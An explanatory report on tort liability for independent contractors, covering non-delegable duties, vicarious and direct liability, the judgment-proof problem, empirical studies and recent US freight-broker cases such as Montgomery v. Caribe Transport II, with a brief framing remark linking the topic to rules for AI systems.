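# Non-delegable duties and liability for independent contractors in tort law, and what they suggest for restrictions on AI systems

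## Contractors, employees and the ways a hirer can be liable

In tort law, a non-delegable duty is a duty to see that reasonable care is taken in a piece of work, whoever does it. The person who owes the duty can hire someone else to do the work but remains responsible for the care taken. In most legal systems, the general rule is that someone who hires an independent contractor (a person who runs their own business and is not an employee) is not liable if the contractor carelessly injures a third person, so long as the hirer chose the contractor with care. Non-delegable duties are exceptions to this rule. Judges in common-law countries (those whose private law grew mainly out of court decisions, such as England, Australia and the United States) have made such exceptions since at least 1861, including for dangerous work, landowners and schools, and they still disagree about the reasons for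 them.

The disagreement now also applies to AI systems, because people who write rules for them have to decide whether a system that is forbidden to do something itself may get another system to do it.

This report uses "hirer" for the person who engages a contractor. Older judgments call that person the "employer", which is confusing because the word also means the boss of an employee.

### What the injured person has to prove

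A tort is a wrongful act or omission that causes harm for which a court will give a remedy, usually money. Negligence is the tort that matters most for contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four things a claimant must ordinarily prove: the defendant owed the claimant a duty, the defendant breached it, the claimant suffered a kind of harm that courts recognise, and the breach caused the harm.

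Suppose a householder wants a new roof on a house beside a public pavement. The householder checks a roofer's references and licence, agrees a price and goes to work. The roofer strips the old tiles without putting up a net or closing the pavement. A tile slides off and breaks a passer-by's shoulder.

The passer-by can easily show that the roofer owed a duty and breached it. Anyone who works above a pavement owes reasonable care to the people below, and a careful roofer would have put up a net. The broken shoulder is the damage. Causation has two parts. The passer-by must show that a net would have prevented the injury, so the claim fails if the tile would have gone through any net a careful roofer would have used. The link between the missing net and the injury must also be direct enough, which mostly means that a reasonable person could have anticipated an injury of that sort, as they easily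 could here. If all four elements hold, the court awards damages for economic losses such as medical bills and for noneconomic ones such as pain.

### Why the roofer is not an employee

The roofer may have no money, so the passer-by will also consider suing the householder. Whether that claim succeeds depends largely on whether the roofer is the householder's employee.

American courts look chiefly at control. *4.14 Independent Contractor*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, defines a contractor as someone whose client neither controls nor has the right to control "the manner and means" of the work. English judges ask whether the worker is carrying on business on their own account. In *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (UK Supreme Court, 2020), 126 people alleged that a doctor, Gordon Bates, had sexually assaulted them during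 medical examinations that the bank required of job applicants. Bates had died in 2009, and they sued the bank. Barclays had arranged the appointments and supplied the form with its questions. But it paid Bates for each report, with no retainer, and he had other patients and could refuse an examination. The court held that he was in business for himself, as a window cleaner or an auditor would be, and the claim failed.

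Some people are not employees on paper but work as if they were. In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB*, another UK Supreme Court judgment, Burrows (2023) lists features a court may weigh in such cases, including payment, the defendant's control over the work, how integral the work is to the organisation, who benefits from it, how appointments begin and end, and whether the role fits into a hierarchy. On that basis, Burrows treated an unpaid elder of a religious congregation as akin to an employee. The roofer is clearly not akin to one. The roofer prices the job, brings the ladders and the crew, and has another customer next week, and the householder can choose the colour of the tiles but not how the crew carries them up.

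### Five possible claims

The passer-by has five possible claims, one against the roofer and four against the householder. The last two rows of the table follow the Judicial Council of California's model jury instructions, *CACI No. 3713. Nondelegable Duty* (2025) and *CACI No. 3709. Ostensible Agent* (2025). "Ostensible" is the Californian term for "apparent".

| Claim | What the passer-by must prove |
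|---|---|
| Negligence, against the roofer | Duty, breach, damage and causation |
| Direct liability of the householder | The same four elements, but about the householder's own conduct, such as a careless choice of roofer |
| Vicarious liability of the householder | The roofer committed a tort; the roofer was an employee or akin to one; the tort was closely connected with the work the householder had authorised |
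| Non-delegable duty of the householder | The householder hired the roofer for a job involving such a duty; the roofer's conduct breached it; the passer-by suffered harm; the roofer's conduct was a substantial factor in causing it |
| Apparent agency | The householder intentionally or carelessly created the impression that the roofer was an employee or agent; the passer-by reasonably believed it and reasonably relied on that belief |

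The claim against the roofer still holds if one of the roofer's crew dropped the tile. The householder hired the roofer, but the roofer employs the crew member and so is vicariously liable.

Direct liability depends on what the householder did. In *Privette v. Superior Court*, a California Supreme Court decision, Kennard (1993) describes a hirer who would be hard to fault. Franklin Privette, a schoolteacher, hired a firm to put a new roof on a duplex he owned, after checking its references and making sure that it had a licence and insured its workers. He was not there when the foreman told a worker, Jesus Contreras, to carry ten five-gallon buckets of hot tar up a ladder. Contreras fell and the tar burned him. He sued Privette for choosing the firm negligently, among other things. The householder beside the pavement took much the same care as Privette, so a direct liability claim by the passer-by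 would probably fail. It would be different if the householder had told the roofer to leave out the net to save money.

Vicarious liability does not require the householder to be at fault. As Burrows explains, a vicariously liable defendant has not committed a tort against the claimant, but pays because somebody else has. The passer-by's claim fails, however, because the passer-by cannot show that the roofer was an employee or anything like one. Where the worker's status is less clear, a claimant can plead vicarious liability alongside careless selection. The plaintiffs in the Minnesota Supreme Court case *Alonzo v. Menholt* at first did this, alleging that a man named Lopez was the employee or agent of a farm.

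An ordinary duty of care requires the householder to be careful only in what they do personally. A non-delegable duty extends to "procuring the careful performance of work delegated to others", as Sumption (2013) put it in *Woodland v Essex County Council*, a case about a school swimming lesson. The roofer's failure to put up a net therefore puts the householder in breach, even if the roofer had good references. The duty still does not guarantee safety. If the roofer had put up a proper net and a freak gust had carried the tile over it, nobody would have been careless, and the passer-by's claims against both the roofer and the householder would fail.

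The judge, not the jury, decides whether the householder owes a non-delegable duty, and establishing that duty is the hard part of the claim. In California, a possessor of land has a non-delegable duty to keep buildings in reasonably safe condition, and is liable for a contractor's negligence even after choosing the contractor carefully. In England, nineteenth-century courts held hirers liable when their contractors created hazards in public places, though Sumption thinks many of the decisions on hazardous work rest on arbitrary distinctions. The passer-by has an arguable case in both California and England.

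A claim of apparent agency would fail for this victim, who had never heard of the roofer or the householder before the accident and so relied on nothing. A sign on the roofer's van would not help, because under the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, the impression of agency cannot come solely from what the supposed agent did. A customer would have a stronger claim. Suppose a hardware chain advertises "our roofing team" and sends a contractor in the chain's overalls, who drops a tile on the person who booked the job. That person can explain that they thought they were dealing with the chain, and why that mattered to them.

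Claimants can plead several grounds of liability at once. In *Henderson Brothers Stores, Inc. v. Smiley*, a California appeal over a fire and a hot roofing job, the plaintiffs relied on negligent selection, nuisance (a tort that protects the use of land) and non-delegable duty against the man who had ordered the work. The trial judge rejected all three without letting the jury decide. The appeal court reversed because the jury should have considered whether hot roofing carried a special danger of fire.

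### Who pays in the end

A householder who is liable to a passer-by under a non-delegable duty has to pay, but may be able to recover the money from the contractor. In *Hughes v Percival* (1883), a builder working on one house cut into the wall it shared with the house next door, and part of both houses collapsed. Lord Blackburn said, in a passage that Sumption quotes, that the owner who hired the builder could hand over the work and bargain for an indemnity, a promise by the builder to reimburse him if things went wrong, but was still liable to his neighbour.

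In California, a hirer who has to pay for a contractor's negligence in dangerous work may be able to claim reimbursement from the contractor even if the contractor never promised it. Kennard calls this right equitable indemnity, and it rests on the contractor's fault. Contribution is the partial version, in which two parties who are both liable to the victim split the damages.

If the roofer is solvent and insured, it hardly matters whether the passer-by sues the roofer or the householder. A householder who pays can recover the money from the roofer, though this takes a second claim. If the roofer is insolvent and uninsured, the passer-by's judgment against the roofer is worth little, and so is the householder's indemnity. Either the passer-by or the householder must then bear the loss, though neither did anything wrong, and the non-delegable duty, if there is one, puts it on the householder.

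Kennard wrote that a main reason for the exception for dangerous work was that courts did not want injured bystanders to depend on the contractor's solvency. If neither the hirer nor the bystander was at fault, courts thought it fairer for the hirer to bear the loss, since the hirer had wanted the work done. Kennard repeated the point in *Toland v. Sunland Housing Group, Inc.* (1998).

A non-delegable duty can greatly increase what a hirer owes, even in a small case. In the California Court of Appeal's *Srithong v. Total Investment Co* (1994), roofers were mopping tar on top of a Los Angeles mini-mall when some of it seeped through a ceiling and burned the arm of a tenant who ran a restaurant below. The tenant's damages were $2,735 for economic loss and $83,000 for noneconomic loss. California's Proposition 51 limits each defendant's liability for noneconomic damages to its share of the fault,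 so the trial judge ordered the mall's owner to pay only 5 percent of the $83,000, plus the economic loss, for a total of $6,885. The appeal court held that the owner's duty to maintain the roof was non-delegable, that liability under such a duty is vicarious, and that Proposition 51 therefore did not apply. The owner became liable for the full $85,735 and was left to seek reimbursement from the roofing company, against which it had already filed a claim for contribution and indemnity. Under the trial judge's order, the tenant would have received only about 8 percent of the award if the roofing company had been insolvent.

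People disagree about how much weight a contractor's possible insolvency deserves. Glanville Williams, a legal scholar writing in the *Cambridge Law Journal* in 1956, argued that contractors are often far wealthier than the people who hire them, and that the occasional insolvent one is too small an evil to justify complicating the law. *Non-delegable Duty of Care* (Low, 2015) recounts that Lady Hale, who sat with Sumption in *Woodland*, replied that this scarcely applies now that large organisations may outsource to much poorer contractors with too little insurance or none. Both situations occur, as when a pensioner hires a national roofing firm or a council hires a sole trader.

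A contractor may also be impossible to find, or may be one of several firms that could have been at fault. In a 2022 case about a motorcycle maker and its dealers, quoted by the Judicial Council of California, the court noted that when the manufacturer is liable for its dealers, the victim doesn't have to prove which business in the chain was careless. A hirer's liability helps less when a lone roofer has vanished, because the passer-by must still prove that the roofer was careless, and must do so without the roofer's evidence. In *Srithong* the trial judge presumed negligence from the accident itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), and the same presumption may well apply to a tile that falls on a pavement.

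There are roughly three views on whether the householder ought to pay. One is that careful hiring is enough, because a person who has picked a competent contractor has done all that the law can fairly require. Williams, who was hostile to the whole idea of a non-delegable duty, is a natural supporter of this view. A second view is that some duties stay personal to whoever owes them because of that person's relationship with the victim. The majority in the High Court of Australia's *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026) took this view, and confined such duties to defendants who have undertaken the care, supervision or control of a person or property, or whose position means they assume a particular responsibility for its safety. A third view is that the exceptions are vicarious liability under another name. Kennard describes the rule for dangerous work as "in effect a form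 of vicarious liability", and Low asks whether it is time to merge the two doctrines, since they lead to the same practical result.

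## The case for ending responsibility with careful hiring

The case for ending responsibility with careful hiring is that a householder who chooses a roofer with care is not at fault when the roofer is careless. If the householder has to pay anyway because the work was for their benefit, it is hard to see where liability would stop. Taxi passengers benefit from the driving and sofa buyers benefit from the delivery, so they could be liable for a driver's carelessness too.

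English judges took half a century to reach this position, and they started from the opposite one.

### How the rule arose

Wambaugh's casebook on agency includes the main English judgments. In *Bush v Steinman* (1799), the owner of a roadside house contracted for its repair. The work passed down a chain of subcontracts to a lime-burner, whose servant left a load of lime in the road, and the plaintiff's carriage overturned on it. The court made the owner pay £12 12s. Chief Justice Eyre agreed but admitted that he had trouble explaining why. He thought it "too large and loose" to hold people liable for every injury that arises from work they have ordered. His colleagues had fewer doubts. Heath worried that the victim might never trace the right subcontractor. Rooke thought that an owner should keep control over the people working on his premises and should not profit from giving it up.

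In *Laugher v Pointer* (1826), a country gentleman visiting London with his own carriage hired a pair of horses for the day from a stable-keeper, who sent a driver with them. The driver ran the carriage into the plaintiff's horse. Two of the four judges would have let the claim against the gentleman go ahead. One of them, Bayley, reasoned that the driver had to follow the gentleman's orders about where to go and how fast, and that a stranger could not easily find out whose servant the driver was. Chief Justice Abbott disagreed. He asked whether a passenger in a hackney coach or a Thames rowing boat must also answer for the coachman or the boatman, and said the idea would shock "the common sense of all men". He added that the stable-keeper was generally as able to pay as the hirer, and as easy to find. Because the court was evenly divided, the claim failed.

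The same question arose in *Quarman v Burnett* (1840). Some elderly ladies owned a carriage and hired horses and a coachman from a Miss Mortlock. They always got the same coachman, paid him two shillings a drive and kept a livery hat for him at their house. One day he went indoors to put the hat away and left the horses unattended, and they bolted and ran into the plaintiff's chaise. The jury found against the ladies, but the Court of Exchequer overturned the verdict. Baron Parke, one of the judges, said that the person liable for a servant is the one who selected him for his skill and care, could remove him for misconduct and gave him orders he had to obey. Here that person was Miss Mortlock. If everyone who benefited from the work were liable too, a shopper would be liable for the shop assistant who carried a parcel home.

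Both cases were about carriages, so lawyers could still argue that *Bush* was good law for land and buildings. *Reedie v London and North Western Railway* (1849) mostly ended that argument. Workmen employed by contractors building a stretch of railway let a stone fall from a truck on an unfinished viaduct, and it killed a man on the road below. His widow sued the railway company. The Exchequer held that the company was not liable, even though it had the right to watch the work and to dismiss incompetent workmen. Baron Rolfe thought the case no different from one in which a contractor repairing the company's engines dropped a piece of iron on a bystander. He left open only whether an owner might be liable for a nuisance on the land.

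American courts also had to decide whether to follow *Bush*. In *Hilliard v. Richardson* (1855), decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, a landowner had engaged a carpenter at a fixed price to repair a building and supply the materials. A teamster working for the carpenter left boards in the highway, and the plaintiff was harmed because of them and sued the landowner. Judge Thomas spent most of the opinion arguing against *Bush*. He wrote that, on its reasoning, the owner of the house could equally have been liable for whoever supplied the coal to burn the lime. The landowner in *Hilliard* had neither done nor ordered the careless act, and had no power to forbid it. At least one American court had followed *Bush*, over a strong dissent, but the trend was against it. In *Wright v. Holbrook* (1872), a New Hampshire court noted a "marked change" in the decisions of Massachusetts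 and New York.

In 1881 Lord Blackburn described the rule as settled law since *Quarman*, in a passage that Sumption quotes. But Blackburn went straight on to discuss the duties that a hirer cannot delegate.

### Four reasons for the rule

The most obvious reason is that a careful hirer is not at fault, and negligence law, as Sumption puts it, is generally based on fault. *A Historical Examination of Vicarious Liability* (2019), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, connects the mid-nineteenth-century rethinking of employers' liability with the rise of ideas about fault, and the dates fit *Quarman* and *Reedie* well. But the absence of fault does not explain where the judges drew the line, because on Parke's reasoning Miss Mortlock was liable for Kemp even though she was no more careless than the ladies were. A supporter of the rule can reasonably reply that vicarious liability is the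 oddity and that courts should keep it small, but must still explain why it should cover employees but not contractors.

Control is supposed to justify treating hirers differently from employers. An employer can tell a coachman to stay with the horses, while the landowner in *Hilliard* could not give the teamster orders. Many hirers are in the landowner's position, but the cases show how hard control is to define. The gentleman in *Laugher* chose the route and the pace, and the railway company in *Reedie* could dismiss bad workmen. Hirers also control things that matter more to safety than instructions do, such as the price, the deadline and whether the contract requires a net. Rooke's point in *Bush* has some force here too, since a hirer usually lacks control because of a contract that the hirer chose to sign. Parke also accepted that a hirer who takes over the management of the horses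 becomes responsible for them, which gives a hirer who fears being sued a reason to avoid any involvement in safety.

The contractor's greater skill is a better argument for householders than for railway companies. People hire roofers because they can't do roofing themselves, and a householder who tried to supervise the crew would probably get in the way. A railway company may well know as much about viaducts as the firm that builds them. It is also an open question whether specialists make work safer. Azari-Rad's *Subcontracting and Injury Rates in Construction* sets out two hypotheses. One is that subcontracting gives each job to the firm best able to manage it, including its dangers. The other is that it shifts danger to firms that tolerate more injuries and puts several crews on one site with nobody coordinating them. Either way, the roofer's skill is a reason for the roofer to do the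 work, but it doesn't settle who should pay when the work goes wrong. A liable householder can still leave the roofer alone and claim the money back afterwards.

The last reason is that the contractor can insure and price the risk more easily. Suppose one roofing job in 2,000 injures somebody and the average injury costs £200,000, so the expected cost is £100 a job. A roofer who does 100 jobs a year can buy one policy and add £100 to each bill, plus something for the insurer's costs. If householders were liable instead, the roofer's bill would fall by about £100, but each householder would need a policy costing about £100. The householder pays roughly the same either way, but one policy is cheaper to run than a hundred, and the roofer's insurer can look at the roofer's record. Abbott made a related point in *Laugher*, that a hirer who had to pay would sue the stable-keeper to get the money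 back, so there would be two lawsuits instead of one.

This seems right as long as the contractor has insurance or money. Abbott assumed that stable-keepers had one or the other. Much of the economic case against the general rule concerns contractors who have neither.

### When the contractor cannot pay

A firm can't lose more than it owns. If an accident would cost far more than that, the firm has too little reason to prevent it, because most of the loss would fall on other people. Economists call this the "judgment-proof problem", according to an American Economic Association summary of research on oil drilling.

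Suppose a job carries a 1 percent chance of an accident costing £10 million, and a precaution costing £50,000 would cut that chance to 0.2 percent. The precaution is worth buying because it reduces the expected loss from £100,000 to £20,000, a saving of £80,000. Now suppose the contractor has assets of £1 million and no insurance. The most it can lose is £1 million, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss only from £10,000 to £2,000. It would spend £50,000 to save £8,000, so it skips the precaution. A contractor would need assets of at least £6.25 million for the precaution to pay for itself.

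Competition makes this worse because the poorer firm can charge less. A contractor rich enough to pay for the whole accident has to add £70,000 to its price, £50,000 for the precaution and £20,000 for the remaining risk. The £1 million firm adds only £10,000, so a hirer with no liability saves £60,000 by choosing it. Checking references may not reveal the problem, because 99 of every 100 jobs done without the precaution end without an accident.

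Liability for the hirer can change the result, depending on how much money the hirer has.

| Who is liable | Most they can lose together | Expected saving from the precaution | Worth £50,000 to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor with £1m | £1m | £8,000 | No |
| That contractor and a hirer with £20m | £10m | £80,000 | Yes |
| That contractor and a hirer with £1m | £2m | £16,000 | No |

The rich hirer expects to recover only £1 million from the contractor after an accident, so it faces a 1 percent chance of losing £9 million, or £90,000 on average. The precaution would cut this to £18,000, saving the hirer £72,000. The contractor would agree to take the precaution for anything over £42,000, which is the precaution's cost minus the £8,000 the contractor would save. Both would therefore gain from a deal at any price between £42,000 and £72,000. The hirer could also choose a richer contractor,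 or insist on one with £10 million of insurance.

A hirer with only £1 million would not bother to reduce the risk of an accident. Making that hirer liable helps the victim by adding £1 million to what they can claim, but the accident is as likely as before.

The deal also fails if the hirer can't tell whether the contractor has taken the precaution. A contractor that takes the extra £42,000 and quietly skips the precaution saves £50,000 and adds only £8,000 to its own expected loss. Sending an inspector is worthwhile only if it costs less than the £30,000 the hirer would gain from the deal. A missing net is easy to see from the pavement, but tired workers and skipped checks are much harder to spot, and the Upjohn Institute, an American research body, notes that managers at host firms often know little about their contractors' safety practices. If the hirer can neither see the care taken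 nor get an insurer to look, liability moves the loss from the victim to the hirer without preventing it.

The objection is strongest for rare, very large accidents and for contractors with almost no money. It doesn't apply to a roofer with £1 million who breaks a passer-by's shoulder, because that roofer can pay for the whole injury and so already has the right incentive.

### Evidence on outsourced risk

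Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for signs that American firms were using small companies to escape liability. They studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, which give a small company time to close before anyone sues. Their article, reprinted as *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (2002), explains why a large firm might spin off the dangerous part of its production to protect its assets. Using a regression on the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980, while liability law was changing, they found more entry where exposure to liability was greater. This fits the theory but is indirect evidence, because a count of new small firms does not show that any of them took over a dangerous task from a large one, or that more workers fell ill as a result.

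*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of pollution under American state laws, gives a reason for caution about such counts. Some of these laws made polluters strictly liable, which means liable even without proof of carelessness. Strict liability made releases of pollution rarer and less severe, after the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution also affects which laws a state adopts. Small firms, which had less to lose, may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily growing in number, so counting firms could miss a shift of dangerous work toward them.

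Injury records are more direct evidence. *Measuring Injuries Along the Subcontracting Chain in the U.S. Construction Industry* (2024) combined census data on construction businesses with a government survey of workplace injuries, and found higher injury rates as work passed down the chain. This seems to fit the second of Azari-Rad's hypotheses better than the first. But firms at the top can choose what to pass down, and they may keep safer work, such as running the site office, and pass down work such as roofing that is more dangerous whoever does it.

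South Korea provides a better test. In its manufacturing industry in 2018, contract workers made up 18 percent of the workforce and 45 percent of the deaths. A 2017 amendment to the Occupational Health and Safety Act extended firms' legal responsibility to contract workers, but only at establishments that had more than 500 workers in 2016. *Outsourcing Workplace Safety* (Ha 2021) compared establishments just above the cutoff with those just below it, which should have been much alike apart from the new law. Establishments above the cutoff cut their contract workers by 18.1 percent and did not hire employees to replace them. Their existing employees worked 2.8 percent more hours, and total employment fell by 1.3 percent. Investment in safety rose, and injuries and deaths among contract workers fell. Safety also improved for direct employees, so the results do not come only from having fewer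 contract workers on site. Profitability fell by 3 percent.

Ha concludes that firms had been outsourcing risky jobs to get rid of their safety duties, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that contractors simply manage danger better. Still, these were large establishments that could afford precautions and watch the work on their own premises, and hirer liability should do the most good in those conditions. The people protected were workers, not passers-by, and the study offers little evidence about a householder who hires someone to fix a leaking roof.

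Texas left responsibility with the firm doing the work, but a 2001 law required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers set premiums partly on each driller's safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental results improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. This is probably the best evidence for supporters of the general rule, because it suggests that compulsory insurance can fix much of the problem without making hirers liable. But this approach needs a legislature willing to require the insurance and insurers who can tell safe firms from dangerous ones. Without them, a solvent hirer who can watch the work may be the only party with both the money and the opportunity to make it safer.

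## Carelessness in choosing, instructing or supervising a contractor

Supporters of the general rule can reply that a hirer is already directly liable for picking a dangerous contractor, giving a dangerous order or running part of the job badly.

American courts often take the detailed rules from the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Second Restatement of Torts (1965) covers the choice of contractor in § 411, the hirer's orders in § 410 and control the hirer retains in § 414. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has replaced parts of the Second. Its § 55 covers careless choices and orders, and § 56 covers retained control, but courts still cite the older section numbers.

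### Choosing the contractor

Under § 411, a hirer is liable for physical harm caused by failing to take reasonable care to hire "a competent and careful contractor". The section applies to work that is likely to hurt someone unless done skilfully and carefully, and to work that fulfils a duty the hirer owes to third persons. Most American states accept this kind of claim. Minnesota joined them in 2024 in *Alonzo v. Menholt*, where the facts leave a lot of room to disagree about what a hirer has to check.

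Richard Menholt grew sugar beets. Every autumn his farm hired Darcy Braaten, a farmer he had known for years, to help haul them. The harvest ran round the clock, so Braaten employed a driver, Alberto Lopez, for the other 12-hour shift. Braaten did not interview Lopez or look up his driving record, and saw his licence only once, from a foot away. One morning in October 2018, near the end of an all-night shift, Lopez crossed the centre line and hit Pedro Alonzo's truck. Lopez had a suspended licence and several convictions for impaired driving. Menholt had never asked how Braaten chose drivers, and later said he would not have wanted Lopez on the job had he known.

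The trial judge thought Menholt had done enough, because the arrangement had worked for years and a hirer who had to check a contractor's staff might as well employ them directly. Most of the appeal panel agreed, because hauling beets takes no special skill and Menholt had no reason to doubt Braaten. One judge would have let a jury decide, since a heavy truck on a public road is dangerous and Menholt had hired a friend without knowing whether he was careful. The Minnesota Supreme Court recognised this type of claim but split evenly on whether the Alonzos' case should go to trial, so the decision against them stood.

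The lone judge seems to have the better argument. If hirers need to ask questions only when they already have doubts, a hirer who never asks will rarely be required to. Asking Braaten how he screened drivers would have taken Menholt a minute. It would be harsh to expect a householder to investigate a roofer's whole crew, but a business that hires drivers every year can reasonably do more.

It is less clear that a hirer has to check the contractor's insurance. The wording of § 411 requires the contractor to be competent and careful, and a roofer with no money can be both. A lack of insurance also doesn't cause the accident. But the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that many American trucking firms are small businesses that may be unable to pay awards above their insurance cover. If § 411 does not make hirers liable for choosing contractors who can't pay damages, it leaves much of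 the judgment-proof problem unsolved.

### *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*

Freight brokers choose contractors for a living. They match companies that have goods to move with trucking firms, called motor carriers, and keep the difference between what the company pays and what the carrier charges. About 28,000 brokers arrange roughly a third of American freight, according to *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), in which the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether crash victims can sue brokers for carelessly choosing a carrier.

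In 2017 Yosniel Varela-Mojena was hauling a load through Illinois when he veered off course and hit Shawn Montgomery's tractor-trailer, which had stopped at the side of the road. Montgomery lost a leg. Varela-Mojena drove for Caribe Transport II, a carrier that the broker C.H. Robinson had hired for the load. Montgomery sued all three. He alleged that C.H. Robinson knew or should have known that hiring Caribe was likely to lead to crashes, because federal regulators had given Caribe a "conditional" safety rating after finding problems with its driver qualifications, working hours, maintenance and crash rate.

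The lower courts threw out the claim against the broker without deciding whether any of this was true. A 1994 federal statute that deregulated trucking bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service" of a carrier or broker. Lawyers call this pre-emption. The statute has an exception for the states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". The federal appeals courts for the Sixth and Ninth Circuits thought a negligent-hiring claim against a broker fits this exception, but those for the Eleventh Circuit and the Seventh, where Montgomery's case was, disagreed.

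On 14 May 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law does not pre-empt such claims. Justice Barrett reasoned that a state's authority over safety includes its negligence law, and that "with respect to" means "concerns". A duty to choose a carrier carefully concerns the trucks that will carry the goods, so the exception applies. C.H. Robinson objected that this reading would leave the statute with nothing to pre-empt. Barrett answered that many state laws about prices and routes are unrelated to safety and would remain barred.

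She had a weaker answer to the objection that, on her reading, Congress would have protected brokers from lawsuits over trips within a state but not over trips between states. A neighbouring provision bars states from regulating brokers' services within a single state, and it has no safety exception. She replied, "Better to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute."

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, agreed with the result but thought the case was close. Congress requires carriers but not brokers to have insurance, which suggests that it didn't expect people to sue brokers. But Congress had also deregulated the economics of trucking while leaving safety law largely alone, and that persuaded him. Federal rules require brokers to pick a registered carrier but otherwise set no safety standard for the choice, so without state negligence law brokers would face almost no legal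 pressure to choose safe carriers.

Kavanaugh also stressed that brokers should not expect to pay after every truck accident. A broker who acted reasonably and used reputable carriers should win, and the victim must also show a close enough link between the hiring and the crash. He admitted that lawsuits and insurance cost brokers money even when they win, and that consumers would pay part of that cost. Trial judges may well quote these limits, but only two justices signed the opinion that sets them out.

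The Court did not decide whether C.H. Robinson was negligent. It sent the case back to the Seventh Circuit, and Montgomery still had to prove his allegations.

Twelve days later the Court declined to hear a broker's appeal in the Sixth Circuit case, which allowed that claim to proceed too (Hinshaw). In June a Texas federal judge relied on *Montgomery* to send another suit against C.H. Robinson back to state court (Chiem 2026, *Texas Judge Remands Broker Liability Suit After Montgomery*). In August the Fifth Circuit revived a suit against the trucking company Penske and its broker affiliate over a fatal 2018 collision (Law360, *5th Circ. Revives Penske Vicarious Liability Suit*). The Texas and Fifth Circuit suits both allege vicarious liability, so the decision is already affecting claims that do not depend on careless selection.

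### What the victim has to prove

*Lipe v. Lupus Superior* may be the first case of this kind to reach a jury since *Montgomery*. In March 2021 a truck ran into stopped traffic in Mississippi, killing its driver and three other people. In July 2026 a Dallas jury awarded $604 million. According to Leffler, in *Lipe v. Lupus Superior, LLC*, the jury assigned 45 percent of the responsibility to the driver, 32 percent to the carrier (Lupus Superior) and 23 percent to the broker (C.H. Robinson). A judge confirmed the verdict in October, and C.H. Robinson is appealing.

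The broker argues that it chose its carrier well. C.H. Robinson (2026) points out that Lupus Superior held a "satisfactory" federal rating, the highest available, and had safely delivered nearly 270 loads for its customers. The plaintiffs argued that the carrier had federal safety alerts against it before the crash. *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling* (Lockridge, 2026) explains that the scores behind those alerts are not public, and a brokers' association complained that the jury saw data no broker could have seen. Rob Carpenter, a safety consultant quoted in the article, replies that public records also contained warnings. Regulators had acted on the carrier's operating authority 28 times in 13 years, mostly by revoking and then restoring it, which Carpenter takes as a sign that its insurance had lapsed and been renewed. Some of the other problems he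 lists came after the crash, so the broker could not have found them in 2021.

A victim who claims that a hirer chose a contractor carelessly has to show that a warning was available at the time, that a careful hirer would have heeded it, and that a different choice would have prevented the harm. Much of the evidence about what the hirer knew is in the hirer's own files. According to *From Preemption to Ordinary Care* (Azam, 2026), before *Montgomery*, brokers in some circuits could end the case before any witness was questioned under oath in preparation for trial. Victims can now get those files more easily, but they still have to find evidence of carelessness in them.

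A claim can fail for lack of causation even when the hirer was plainly careless. Suppose a broker ignores a carrier's record of bad brakes, and the carrier's driver then crashes because he fell asleep, while the brakes were working properly. A court could well conclude that the broker's mistake did not cause the crash. The claim also fails if the driver was not careless at all. TIDA's *Virginia* describes a Fourth Circuit decision that held this in a case about a trucking company's own employee.

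The hardest case for a victim is a contractor with a clean record, because a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare accidents. C.H. Robinson told Lockridge that it sees one serious accident claim for every 500 million miles its customers' loads travel. Suppose the 270 loads averaged 1,000 miles each, or 270,000 miles in all. A carrier ten times as dangerous as the average would have one serious claim per 50 million miles, and would still have about a 99.5 percent chance of finishing those loads without one. An average carrier's chance would be about 99.95 percent, so the 270 safe loads are almost no help in telling the two apart.

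Inspection results are more useful than records of fatal crashes because inspectors find worn tyres far more often than trucks kill people. Even so, a hirer cannot predict from any check when a competent driver will be careless. If that carelessness injures someone, a hirer who vetted the carrier properly owes nothing under § 411, even if the carrier cannot pay.

### Orders and retained control

A hirer who chooses a good contractor can still be careless in instructing them. Under § 410, a hirer who negligently gives an order is liable for what the contractor does in obeying it, as if the hirer had done it. A simple example is the householder who tells a good roofer to leave out the net.

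Quimbee's *Beaudoin v. Texaco, Inc* summarises a case with a less direct order. A worker named Beaudoin arrived at a Texaco site before dawn, where nobody had put up lights. He began uncoiling wire from a spool, and the loose end hit his eye and left it legally blind. The Texaco employee who was supposed to supervise turned up afterwards. Beaudoin argued that Texaco had been negligent both in requiring work in the dark and in failing to supervise it. The jury put 60 percent of the fault on the contractor, Wireline, which was immune from suit, and 30 percent on Beaudoin, leaving 10 percent for Texaco. So a hirer's own fault may be real and still cover only a small part of the loss. (California also limits claims by a contractor's workers against the hirer.)

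Under section 414, a hirer who hands over work but "retains the control of any part of the work" must use that control with reasonable care. A householder who insists on deciding when the pavement closes, and forgets to close it, would be liable for that mistake. The right to check progress or stop the job is usually not enough control for the section to apply, because almost every hirer has that right.

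The Illinois Supreme Court considered § 414 in a case about work that the Union Pacific railroad had given to a contractor, Happ's. Esposito's *A Court's Silence Broken* explains that the court limited § 414 to the hirer's own negligence and treated the written contract as the "best indicator" of who had control. The contract required Happ's to provide the labour, tools and supervision, and the railroad won. Relying on the contract makes the law predictable, but it also lets a hirer with good lawyers draft a contract that disclaims control, unless the victim can show that the hirer behaved differently on site.

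### Whether it pays to look away

If control leads to liability, a cautious hirer may keep as little control as possible. IADC's *Liability for Injuries to Subcontractors* describes a North Carolina general contractor whose only direction to its framing subcontractor was to supply framers and "go and work". The general contractor was not liable for retained control because it had left the subcontractor free to do the job its own way. A more conscientious firm that sent someone to check the scaffolding would have been easier to sue.

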